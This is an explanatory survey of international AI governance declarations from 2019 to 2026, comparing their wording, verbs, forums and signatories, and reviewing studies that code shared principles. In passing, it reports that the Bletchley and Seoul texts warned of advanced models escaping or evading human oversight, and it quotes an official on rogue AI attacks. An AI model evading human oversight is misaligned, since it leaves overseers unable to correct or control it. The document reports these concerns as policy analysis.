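# Convergence of international AI governance declarations among states at different levels of technological advancement

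## The declarations, who makes them and what they bind

An international declaration on artificial intelligence (AI) governance is a text that several governments adopt or endorse together and that sets out aims or principles for AI without creating legal duties. Summit and ministerial statements count as declarations, whatever their titles. The first with wide backing date from 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich market democracies, adopted a set of AI principles and the G20, a group of the largest economies, adopted them the following month. Governments have issued dozens more since. In 2024 a UN advisory body wrote of "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" from governments, companies and international organisations. Natorski (2025) quotes that line in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*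 to point out the paradox that frameworks are multiplying while only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most important ones.

The declarations share much of their wording. Whether this amounts to agreement depends first on what a government does and does not do when it puts its name to one.

### Why governments choose texts that do not bind

A treaty is legally binding. Governments sign it and then ratify it, in many countries only after a vote in parliament, and a state that ignores it after that breaks the law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty of this kind for signature in September 2024, the Framework Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. A declaration, by contrast, can be endorsed by a minister on the day without a vote in the legislature, and no court can enforce it. It rests on political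 expectation alone, which means that other governments, journalists and voters can cite the text and ask why a state's practice differs.

The lack of legal force that makes declarations weak also makes them attractive to governments. Officials drafting a text on AI cannot know what models will do in two years, and a declaration is easy to revise. The OECD updated its 2019 principles in May 2024 without a round of ratifications. An American president can endorse a declaration without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Governments that distrust each other can agree on a text because it barely limits what they can do. States with few engineers can accept the same wording as states with many, because each can carry it out at its own pace or not at all.

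In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), the most recent of the large texts, the G20's ministers called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty". They wanted members to apply the principles flexibly, taking account of their own laws and circumstances. All three lists of measures open with "We aim to", where a treaty would use "shall".

Non-binding texts still differ in weight. UNESCO's constitution obliges member states to submit each of its recommendations to their competent authorities within about a year. Its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI therefore came with a small procedural duty, even though its content is not binding. The OECD expects states that adhere to a recommendation to do their utmost to carry it out. UN General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations to states, but they can establish new UN bodies and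 processes. Resolution 79/325 of August 2025, for example, created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

### Adopting, endorsing and taking note

Adoption is the formal act by which a body makes a text its own, as when the General Assembly adopts a resolution. Adoption by consensus means that no member asked for a vote. A government with doubts can let a text pass in silence, so consensus is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it sounds.

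To endorse a text is to approve it, usually once it is finished. States endorse the AI summit declarations by name, so the list of endorsers can grow. Fortune, in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), counted 88 countries and organisations days after the February 2026 summit. The copy posted by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, and the one from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92. The three additional names are Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which presumably joined late.

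"Take note" misleads outsiders more often than any other phrase. In decision 55/488 of September 2001, *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"*, the UN General Assembly stated that these are "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The UN's guide for drafters, *Drafting Resolutions*, has separate entries for "adopts", "endorses" and "takes note", along with "notes with approval" and "notes with concern" for delegations that want to express a view.

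The decision strictly governs only the General Assembly's own texts, but foreign ministries use the same vocabulary elsewhere, including in the New Delhi Declaration. States endorsed that declaration as a whole, but within it they used "take note" six times, nearly always for the summit's concrete products: a charter on wider access to AI resources, a platform for sharing successful applications, a network of scientific institutions, and guidance on retraining workers. A government could therefore endorse the declaration and remain formally neutral on the charter.

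The G20 made a similar distinction at the start. In the annex to the ministerial statement of the G20 (2019), members *support* five principles for trustworthy AI but only *take note of* five recommendations on national policy and international cooperation. Summaries tend to omit this distinction. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, lists the statement simply as the G20's endorsement of the OECD recommendations. "Support", "welcome", "recognise" and "acknowledge" fall between endorsing and taking note, but there is no agreed scale for ranking them. In September 2026 the G20 ministers "acknowledge" the 2019 principles and "support" the new ones. "Support" probably expresses more approval.

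### Summits, clubs and universal bodies

Who can agree to a text depends on where governments negotiate it. The AI summit series, which began at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023 and went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, has no members. Each host invites states, chooses the theme and runs the drafting, and the next host starts afresh. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the series has no secretariat, no governing framework and no way to track from one summit to the next whether anyone has kept a commitment. The paper focuses on a larger role for civil society, but the gap matters just as much for governments. Even a single summit can produce texts with different signatories. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed one text on 21 May 2024, and the ministers of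 27 countries and the EU signed another the next day (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

Clubs have fixed memberships. The G7 consists of seven rich democracies and the EU, whose laws and alliances are already similar. BRICS, which grew out of a grouping of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, gives large developing economies a forum without the United States. The OECD has a permanent staff and lets non-members adhere to its recommendations. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and the EU, so its consensus texts require agreement between rivals that don't sit together in the other clubs.

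Practically every state has a seat in the UN and UNESCO, whether or not it has an AI industry. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, the first on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and the second on capacity-building, meaning help with the infrastructure, skills, data and institutions that a state needs to develop, use and govern AI. The Global Digital Compact followed that September, and then the panel and the dialogue. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for this UN work to become the centre of a global system. Not every state with a seat takes part, however. The UN's page *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries at the first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, while the UN has 193 member states.

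Companies now sit in on many of these meetings. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI, among others, to lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Natorski argues that such occasions can make the hierarchy between states and companies less clear without changing it, because states still set the agenda, negotiate the text and decide how to carry it out.

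The main texts, in order of date:

| Date | Text | Forum and type of membership | Who agreed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | OECD: club, open to adherence by others | OECD Council, plus adhering states |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | G20: club | Trade and digital ministers |
| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO: universal | General Conference |
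| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | G7: club | Leaders |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | AI summit series: invited states | Governments at the summit |
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | UN General Assembly: universal | Member states, by consensus |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Seoul Ministerial Statement | AI summit series: invited states | Leaders; a wider group of ministers |
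| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, on AI capacity-building | UN General Assembly: universal | Member states, by consensus |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN General Assembly: universal | Member states, at the Summit of the Future |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | AI summit series: invited states | Some of the governments present |
| July 2025 | Statement on the global governance of AI | BRICS: club | Leaders |
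| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | AI summit series: invited states | Endorsing states, the EU and a UN fund |
| September 2026 | Innovation Ministerial Statement, with the Carolina Principles | G20: club | Ministers |

Regional groups have also issued declarations, including the Santiago Declaration in Latin America (October 2023) and one from an African summit in Kigali (April 2025). The ITU list contains a "New Delhi Declaration" of July 2024 that, despite its name, is unrelated to the 2026 summit text. It comes from the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller body now part of the OECD's work.

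The G20 process in the last row of the table is unfinished. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced on 2 September, in *G20 Innovation Ministerial* (2026), that ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, had reached consensus on both texts. The Carolina Principles then go to the G20's leaders for formal adoption, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom in *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, the leaders have not met, but their summit will take place on 14 and 15 December at the Trump National Doral resort near Miami, as WLRN reported in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The host also influences which members take part. The Romanian agency Mediafax reports in *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* that South Africa, a full member, received no invitation, and that Russia will send a senior official in place of President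 Vladimir Putin.

The second session of the UN dialogue runs on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. The fifth AI summit takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates is due to host the next one in 2028.

### Leading AI states, middle powers and adopter states

Tanzania and the United States appear on the same list of endorsers, though their positions in AI have little in common. The United States and China lead in AI. They produce most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and have most of the world's compute, the specialised computing power needed to train and run such models. The UN's scientific panel put their combined share at about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers.

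Middle powers have sizeable AI research or industry of their own but depend on the leading states for frontier models or chips. In France, for example, Mistral AI builds general-purpose models on chips designed by the American firm Nvidia. Fortune reported that many who attended the New Delhi summit hoped it would give such countries a way to shape AI, so that a handful of American and Chinese companies would not keep most of the benefits.

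Adopter states mainly use AI that others build, but they can still take an active part in its governance. In Rwanda, an adopter, ministers signed the Seoul statement, Kigali hosted the African summit, and in July 2026 the president helped launch an international commission on AI under the ITU.

These groups do not match the more familiar division between the Global North and the Global South, which correspond to the UN's developed and developing economies. China is a leading AI state and India a middle power, but both belong to the South. Several small European states belong to the North but mostly adopt AI. The boundaries between the groups are also imprecise, because one strong laboratory or large data centre can change which group a country seems to belong to.

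### Three senses of convergence

Commentators who write that AI governance is "converging" may mean convergence in wording, participation or conduct. Wording converges when declarations come to state the same principles. Participation converges when the same states, or more of them, endorse the same declarations. Conduct converges when states' laws, institutions and spending become more alike in the ways the declarations describe.

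In February 2026 the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which called for more international cooperation. By July each was gathering its own group of countries. Tanner and colleagues record that 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI partnership at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. They also record that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Neither side broke a promise, because the declaration did not ask anyone to stay out of rival groups, but the list of endorsers alone gave no sign of the split.

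Wording can also carry over from one declaration to the next while fewer states sign. In 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious and even catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Half a year later, ministers in Seoul addressed the same concern in more detail, including models that might evade human oversight, but China was not among the signatories.

States can adopt similar practices without signing the same declaration. The Seoul ministers recognised a role for governments in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models. China never signed that statement, but its regulations on AI-generated content include safety assessment, as the World Internet Conference describes. The United States did sign, and in June 2026, under a different president, it set up a framework through which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before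 release. The two approaches are only loosely similar, since the Chinese rules are law and the American framework is voluntary.

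## What the texts have in common and where they part

Convergence in wording is the easiest of the three kinds to check, because it requires only reading the documents. Seven texts cover 2019 to 2026, and the United States, China or both endorsed each of them.

The oldest text is the G20's AI principles (2019). Four come from the AI summits: the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), the AI Action Summit's Paris statement (2025), and the New Delhi Declaration, reprinted in full in Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). BRICS leaders issued a statement on the global governance of AI in July 2025. The newest is the G20's ministerial statement of September 2026, grouped here with the Carolina Principles, which the same ministers supported.

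What endorsers committed themselves to, or called for, on each subject:

| | G20 2019 | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | BRICS 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | G20 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk | AI systems that are "robust, secure and safe"; risk management by those who build and run them | Identify frontier risks together; build risk-based national policies | Create or expand safety institutes; cooperate on safety research | Keep addressing risks to information integrity | Address "immediate and long-term risks" under national policies; prevent misuse | Recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" | Scale up "secure and trustworthy" AI; manage risk in supervised trials |
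| Human rights | Those who build and run AI respect human rights and "democratic values" | Recognise that protection of human rights "needs to be addressed" | Cooperate to protect human rights and "democratic values" | AI that is "human rights based" | Uphold "fundamental rights"; protect workers | Nothing | Respect "fundamental freedoms" |
| Transparency and accountability | Disclose enough for people to challenge outcomes; answer for systems | Encourage developers to be open about plans for dangerous capabilities | Possibly share information about models | "Continue the work on AI transparency" | Human supervision, independent audits, "effective accountability mechanisms" | Nothing | Transparent research funding and procurement; accountable public institutions |
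| Access and capacity-building | Promote capacity-building and skills | Welcome policies that help developing countries build capacity | Bridge "AI and digital divides" | Reduce digital divides; assist developing countries | Ease access to technology, "critical components" and finance | Recognise the importance of affordable access; take note of a charter | Train workers; promote voluntary cooperation |
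| National sovereignty | Nothing beyond regard for national circumstances | Approaches may differ with "national circumstances" | Nothing; make national frameworks work together | Countries own their "transition strategies" | Each country's right to its own rules and "technological autonomy" | Cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty" | "Preserve national sovereignty" |
| Environment | AI that helps protect "natural environments" | Use AI for clean energy, biodiversity and climate | Frameworks that promote environmentally sustainable AI | Sustainable AI; an observatory on its energy use | Minimise emissions, energy and water use, and waste | Stress energy-efficient systems | Nothing |
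| Regulation | Adapt rules to encourage innovation (only "takes note") | Consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach | Risk-based frameworks; support for "supervisory bodies" | Align governance efforts; avoid market concentration | Avoid "regulatory fragmentation"; fair market rules | Industry-led voluntary measures; policies that "enable innovation" | Existing sector rules "where appropriate"; new rules for gaps |

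### What recurs, what vanishes and what arrives

All seven texts share the goals of trust, innovation, wider access to AI and international cooperation, but hardly any government opposes these. Trust, for example, appeals both to governments that want strict rules for AI, because they think rules create trust, and to governments that want few rules, because people use what they trust.

The texts also leave out military AI. A note in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits it to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits, and BRICS leaders limited their guidelines to the non-military domain. Rival states would probably find it hardest to agree on military AI.

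Human rights have become less prominent in the declarations. In 2019 every G20 member, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, supported the principle that the people and organisations behind an AI system should respect human rights and "democratic values". The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts all mention human rights too. BRICS leaders wrote of "fundamental rights" and of a right to development. The New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention rights of any kind, and the G20 ministers of 2026 used "fundamental freedoms". They also acknowledged the 2019 principles, so the older wording still stands, but they chose not to repeat it.

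The New Delhi declaration still uses the word "democratic", but with a different meaning than the Seoul declaration. In Seoul, leaders called for cooperation to protect "democratic values", which refers to how countries govern themselves. In New Delhi, states took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, where "democratic" means that many countries get access to the technology.

The five principles of 2019 included transparency and accountability for AI systems. Organisations running a system were to tell people when they were dealing with AI and give those it harmed enough information to challenge its decisions. A person whose bank refused a loan on an algorithm's advice could cite this text. BRICS leaders added independent audits and transparency about a model's inputs and outputs. The New Delhi text contains neither "transparency" nor "accountability". In 2026 the G20's ministers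 applied both words to their own administration, including how governments award research grants and buy technology.

The word "sovereignty" does not appear in any of the texts from 2019 to the Paris summit. BRICS leaders then made "digital sovereignty" one of their central ideas, and both 2026 texts contain the term, though it supports different conclusions. In the BRICS version, each country may write its own rules and develop its own technology, with a strong United Nations at the core of global governance. The G20 ministers did not tie sovereignty to any institution and only allowed for "engagement in international discussions". China and Russia endorsed both the BRICS and the G20 versions.

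Environmental concerns entered the texts gradually but are absent from the latest. At Bletchley, governments saw climate and biodiversity as problems that AI could help with. In Paris they discussed AI's own energy use, for the first time at a summit, and welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency. BRICS leaders added water, materials and electronic waste. In New Delhi, endorsers stressed energy-efficient systems and observed that affordable AI may widen access. The G20 texts of September 2026 have nothing on climate or AI's energy use. The phrase "sustainable development" appears in all five texts up to 2025 but in none from 2026.

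Intellectual property has received more space over the same period. It was one item in a list in the Paris text and has its own part in the 2026 ministerial statement. G20 members disagree about whether developers need permission to train models on copyrighted work. The ministers accommodated each member's law by naming both prior consent and exceptions to copyright, recognising that these doctrines had played a critical role "in some members' jurisdictions", and leaving their application to each member's own legal process.

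### From safety to access and growth

The summit texts changed more than any others. The word "risk", counting "risks" and "risk-based", occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, five times in the Seoul Declaration and its annex, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration. The documents' lengths differ far less than these counts do.

At Bletchley, governments worried that people would deliberately misuse frontier models and that systems would escape human control because nobody fully understands what they can do. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies to deal with them. Six months later in Seoul, leaders added innovation and inclusivity to safety as "inter-related goals", but the most detailed passages were still about safety. The annex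 lists joint steps that governments might take, such as exchanging model evaluations and monitoring safety incidents.

The Paris statement lists six priorities, the first of which is to make AI accessible so as to reduce digital divides. Safety appears in the priorities as one of seven adjectives in a list. A later paragraph commends the earlier summits for their work on safety but only notes the voluntary commitments that came out of them. In New Delhi, "secure and trusted AI" was one of seven pillars. The others included economic growth, science, skills and access to AI resources.

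Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that the Bletchley text repeats "risk" and "safety", while the Delhi declaration uses neither word. The final Delhi text does not contain "safe" or "harm" either.

Bologa slightly misquotes the New Delhi declaration as stating that "potential security aspects remain important". Governments endorsed a weaker statement, that "deepening our understanding" of those aspects remains important. The exact wording helps Bologa's case, because it closely resembles a sentence from Bletchley, where governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The New Delhi sentence replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important". It reads like a softened copy, although only the drafts could confirm that.

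A declaration can address a subject without naming it. New Delhi's endorsers wanted AI to be secure and robust, and they recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform of tools, benchmarks and best practices. Fortune also describes two voluntary safety commitments that Indian and global AI firms signed at the summit, separately from the declaration. But security normally means protection against attack and tampering. A model can be secure in that sense and still give a user dangerous help or act against its developer's intentions, the problems governments singled out at Bletchley.

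The trend is also limited to the summit series. Five months after Paris, BRICS leaders used "risk" or "risks" ten times. They were also the only group of the seven to address artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match people across most kinds of work. They asked for a "prudent approach" to it, but the danger they described was that a few actors would control it and leave other countries dependent on them. The Bletchley Declaration instead warned about what the most capable models might do. Two governments that agree advanced AI is dangerous could therefore want opposite remedies, since restricting access to a powerful model reduces misuse but increases dependence.

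Growth was already a goal in 2019, when the G20 ministers wanted to remove barriers to innovation and praised regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed. The same statement set out principles on human rights, transparency and safety. Seven years later, the growth agenda had expanded, but most of the content on those principles had been reduced to a few adjectives.

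### What the Carolina Principles ask of regulators

Press reports presented the Carolina Principles as opposing new regulators. In Bloomberg's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, Eastland wrote that the document calls on G20 nations to apply sector-specific approaches and to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". TechRepublic gave the same reading in its headline, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

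The point about sector-specific approaches matches the text, in which ministers aim to apply existing sectoral frameworks to emerging technologies. A medicines regulator, for instance, would deal with medical AI using the expertise and enforcement powers it already has. The point about new regulatory bodies does not match, because neither the G20's principles nor the accompanying statement contains a clause for or against them.

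In the nearest clause, ministers aim to focus any new regulation on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address, and to fill gaps without duplicating protections. A government could comply with that clause and still create an AI regulator if it decided that no existing agency covered the gap. The preference for existing frameworks applies only "where appropriate", which each government judges for itself.

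The press reading probably comes from Washington's position before the meeting. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported on 1 September in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the United States would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. The text of 2 September contains no such commitment. As Stan observes, the EU, with its AI Act in force, had already built what Washington was arguing against, and it would have been awkward for the EU to endorse a flat rejection of new bodies.

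The text also does not express a preference for rules focused on demonstrated harms over hypothetical risks, although TechRepublic reports that it does. The reported preference closely resembles advice that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, gave in Chapel Hill, where he urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm". The ministers' wording is milder. They want performance-based standards that weigh risks against opportunities where appropriate, and they want regulators to update rules that no longer fit the technology. One clause is closer to the industry's view. It says governments that assess a regulation should consider the "opportunity cost" of adopting a technology late or not at all, but the text has no matching clause on the cost of adopting it too early.

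The G20 ministers' 2026 text marks a change from what leaders supported in Seoul in 2024, even without the line that reporters attributed to it. In Seoul, leaders from the United States and other countries supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and other institutions "including supervisory bodies". The G20 ministers no longer encouraged such bodies, though they did not forbid them.

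### "Trustworthy" in four texts

Since "trustworthy" is in all seven texts, it is a good word for testing whether shared wording carries shared content.

Under the G20's 2019 AI principles, an AI system is "trustworthy" if the people responsible for it follow all five. The safety principle is that any system, whether a bank's credit model or a chatbot, should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in adverse conditions, without posing an "unreasonable safety risk". Those who run it should keep records of data and decisions so that others can trace what went wrong, and should manage risk at every phase of the system's life.

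The Bletchley Declaration calls for all AI to be safe and trustworthy, but its detailed passages concern frontier models, which it warns could cause catastrophic harm. It places responsibility mainly on developers, who should test and evaluate their systems and be open about how they plan to "measure, monitor and mitigate" dangerous capabilities.

The New Delhi Declaration drops "safe" and gives "trustworthy" a new purpose. It describes "secure", "trustworthy" and "robust" AI as "foundational to building trust" and to maximizing the technology's benefits for society and the economy. Trust has become a condition for people to adopt AI, and the declaration relies largely on shared tools and voluntary, industry-led measures to build it.

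By September 2026 the G20's ministers were using "secure and trustworthy" mostly for AI in public services, such as hospitals, schools, transport and emergency management. The conditions they listed are those of a well-run government computing project: good data, privacy protection, reliable networks, sensible procurement and trained staff. In the section on standards, they also encouraged wider access to "secure and trustworthy" models and affirmed that consumers would decide, through free competition, which models suit them best. The section on supply chains instead uses "secure and reliable", to describe digital infrastructure. The word "safety" occurs once in the statement, in a passage on comparing test data between trading partners.

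Two organisations could both honestly report that they were working on trustworthy AI while doing quite different work. A laboratory might check whether its newest model would help someone make a pathogen, which Bletchley's endorsers wanted but the G20 texts of 2026 do not request. A health ministry might pilot an appointment system, measure the results and protect patients' data. The G20 ministers of 2026 had this kind of work in mind, but Bletchley's passages on frontier models do not apply to it.

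### From "we will" to "we take note of"

Two texts can contain the same principle and still set very different expectations for a government. Much depends on the verb, and one way to grade verbs is by what a government would have to do to fall short.

| Verb | Example | What would count as falling short |
|---|---|---|
| "We will" | G20 2026: pursue practical measures to develop and procure AI | Taking no such measures |
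| "We resolve to" | Bletchley: support an international network of research on frontier safety | Withholding support from the network |
| "We aim to" | G20 2026: invest in foundational research | Hard to show, since a failed or feeble attempt is still an attempt |
| "We encourage" | Bletchley: openness by those who develop frontier AI | Discouraging it; the work itself falls to others |
| "We recognise the importance of" | New Delhi: affordable access to AI resources | Denying that it matters |
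| "We take note of" | New Delhi: the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Nothing |

The texts differ greatly in which of these verbs they favour. Bletchley uses "we resolve" four times, each time to introduce a task. New Delhi uses "we recognise" and "take note" six times each, and "we will" only once, where endorsers promise to "work to foster shared understanding". Although neither text is binding, New Delhi uses the word "voluntary" ten times and Bletchley does not use it at all.

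BRICS leaders often used "must", the strongest verb in any of the seven texts, but its subject is often AI itself. Under headings such as "AI Must be Inclusive" and "Discriminatory Bias must be Mitigated", no particular government has to do anything. Where the leaders made themselves the subject, as in "we must strengthen AI international governance through the United Nations system", the task is collective, so no member could fail at it alone. The 2019 principles rely on "should" and address the people who build and run AI, so they give governments little to do outside the section that members only took note of.

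Verbs also vary within a single text, and ministers made their firmest promises on matters where their governments were least likely to disagree. In Chapel Hill, they used "we will" for practical measures to adopt AI in public services, for workforce skills and for working with companies on supply chains. The Carolina Principles, the part meant to shape regulation, use "we aim to" throughout. A companion text on training, *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* from the G20 (2026), uses "we will seek to", a firm verb followed by a soft one.

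The five texts use very different verbs when they discuss poorer countries' access to AI, a difference that a count of principles would not show. At Bletchley, governments "welcome" policies that could help developing countries build capacity. In Paris, the founding members of a new public-interest platform reported that they "have launched" it to help with needs including data, computing power and finance. BRICS leaders "underline" cooperation on access to AI technology and its critical components. In New Delhi, states "recognise the importance" of affordability and "take note of" the charter. The Carolina Principles "aim to" promote voluntary capacity-building. The Paris text could be the most useful to an official in an adopter state who needs compute next year, because it refers to an organisation that the official can write to.

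A qualifier can matter more than the firm verb beside it. The G20 ministers "seek to identify and address" barriers to trade such as "unnecessary" requirements to store data inside a country. Governments with such requirements can support this clause if they consider their own necessary. China and Russia could therefore endorse it a year after they joined other BRICS leaders in encouraging "data sovereignty".

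### What the wording leaves open

None of this establishes what the signatories meant. TechRepublic attributes China's support for the Carolina Principles to "tactical pragmatism", on the theory that both leading states gain from weak rules. That may be right, but the text is equally consistent with a sincere preference for sectoral rules, or with indifference to a document that places no burden on China. Participants who had just backed the same text also described it differently. Eastland quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, as wanting "more growth and innovation around the world". In the same report, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission was also eager for innovation, but she warned of attacks by rogue AI models and wanted governments to prepare for such risks together.

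It is just as hard to infer states' conduct from a text. On the day ministers encouraged one another to promote access to secure and trustworthy AI models, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, indicated there was no reason to ease the restrictions on advanced chip exports to China. The two positions do not formally conflict, because that sentence in the ministers' statement is about models and the restrictions are on chips. The wording does not show whether the drafters chose "models" for that reason.

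## Studies that count and code the principles

Close reading can show how a phrase changes meaning between texts, but the reader chooses which texts and phrases to compare. To compare documents more systematically, researchers list concepts, such as privacy or human oversight, check every document for them and count the matches. They call this coding, and each concept is a code.

The first large surveys covered guidelines of every kind, including those of companies and professional bodies. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) examined 84 documents. Five principles (transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy) each appeared in more than half of the documents, but no principle appeared in all 84. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 documents and counted 17 principles. Few of the documents in either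 survey came from the Global South, so the agreement they found was largely among institutions in rich countries.

### A worked example of overlap

The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, is the number of concepts that two documents share divided by the number of distinct concepts across both. It ranges from 0, when the documents share no concepts, to 1, when their lists of concepts are identical.

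For example, if a coder finds 10 concepts in Declaration A and 12 in Declaration B, and eight of them are in both, the declarations together contain 10 + 12 − 8 = 14 different concepts. Their overlap is 8/14, or 0.57.

Suppose one of the eight is outside testing of powerful AI models. Under Declaration A, developers "must" let outside experts test a model before release, while under Declaration B they "may" do so. The coder ticks "testing" for both, and the overlap is still 0.57, although Declaration B doesn't require any testing. The score would be the same even if A were a treaty and B a press statement, because the index depends only on which concepts are present.

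### Eighteen concepts in six documents

In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) coded 13 documents from international institutions, looking for what each institution regards as successful AI. The documents date from 2018 to 2025 and come from EU bodies, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe.

A legal researcher coded six of the 13 documents by hand, building the list of concepts while reading by adding each one that seemed both present and important. The final list had 75 concepts, of which 18 (24%) appeared in all six documents.

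| Document | Concepts found | Some of the key concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group | 51 | Trustworthy AI, fundamental rights, robustness |
| OECD recommendation | 39 | Privacy, labour, human rights, risk |
| G20 ministerial statement of 2019 | 45 | Sustainable development, innovation, economy |
| UNESCO recommendation | 49 | Human rights, environmental protection, gender equality |
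| Council of Europe convention | 30 | Human rights, democracy, rule of law |
| EU AI Act | 59 | Risk, fundamental rights, human oversight |

(The paper's method section names a UN report in place of the convention, but its results list the convention.)

Eighteen shared concepts is a fairly high number for six texts with such different purposes. But the texts include a law, a treaty and several non-binding documents, and the count gives a concept the same weight in each.

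The overlap score also depends on how many concepts each text contains. The convention has 30 and the AI Act 59, so even if the Act contained every concept in the convention, their overlap would be only 30/59, or 0.51. The totals alone are also not enough to work out how similar two lists are. The OECD and G20 texts have 39 and 45 concepts and share at least 18, so their overlap could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.87.

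For the automated part, the team ran all 13 documents through BERTopic, a program that groups sentences with similar meanings and lists the words typical of each group. Two team members, with expertise in law and computer science, labelled each group. This gave 100 topics in the EU documents and 58 in the others, with 26 appearing in both. By the formula above, the overlap is 26/132, or about 0.20.

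That low figure probably reflects a difference between laws and declarations more than one between Europe and the rest of the world. Four of the eight EU documents, the AI Act and its accompanying texts, deal with enforcement, risk classes and technical compliance, while the EU's earlier guidelines were about ethics and trust. Outside the EU, common topics included sustainable development, global cooperation and computing infrastructure. The OECD, G20 and UN texts resembled each other on many topics, while those from UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the EU put more emphasis on vulnerable groups.

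Golpayegani and colleagues found that all the institutions considered trustworthy AI achievable and wanted people outside government to help govern it, but disagreed about whether companies should regulate themselves or share the task with the state. The paper describes "same terminology, different values" in the use of words such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric", which fits the four meanings of "trustworthy" in the declarations from 2019 to 2026. The team proposes shared, machine-readable vocabularies in which institutions would define their terms, which would expose disagreements but not settle them.

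### Shared themes in four forums

European texts make up most of that collection. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) instead covers 327 documents from 2015 to 2024, drawn from the G20, the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. A language model did the first round of coding, and the researchers checked its quotations by hand and developed the themes themselves.

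The study reports that all four forums (the African Union, APEC, ASEAN and the G20) prioritise the same ten themes, including education and skills, gender equality, work, climate and international cooperation. But in its own lists of each forum's 15 most frequent themes, only the African Union's contains all ten. APEC's list omits international cooperation, and the ASEAN and G20 lists omit work. Some of the ten, such as "policy development" and "AI strategy and policy", are so broad that any organisation publishing policy papers on AI will score on them, and a match on them therefore means little. The narrower theme of AI risks is in the top 15 for the African Union and the G20 but not for APEC or ASEAN.

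The study's central idea is functional equivalence, meaning that different rules can do the same job. To reduce bias, for instance, APEC favours supervised trials, ASEAN wants safeguards when an organisation deploys a system, the African Union wants to close the social gaps that AI might widen, and the G20 calls for more varied training data. Turobov and colleagues conclude that "the safety outcome is the same". Policy documents cannot support this conclusion, because it depends on how much bias remains under each approach, for example in hiring software, and the study did not measure that.

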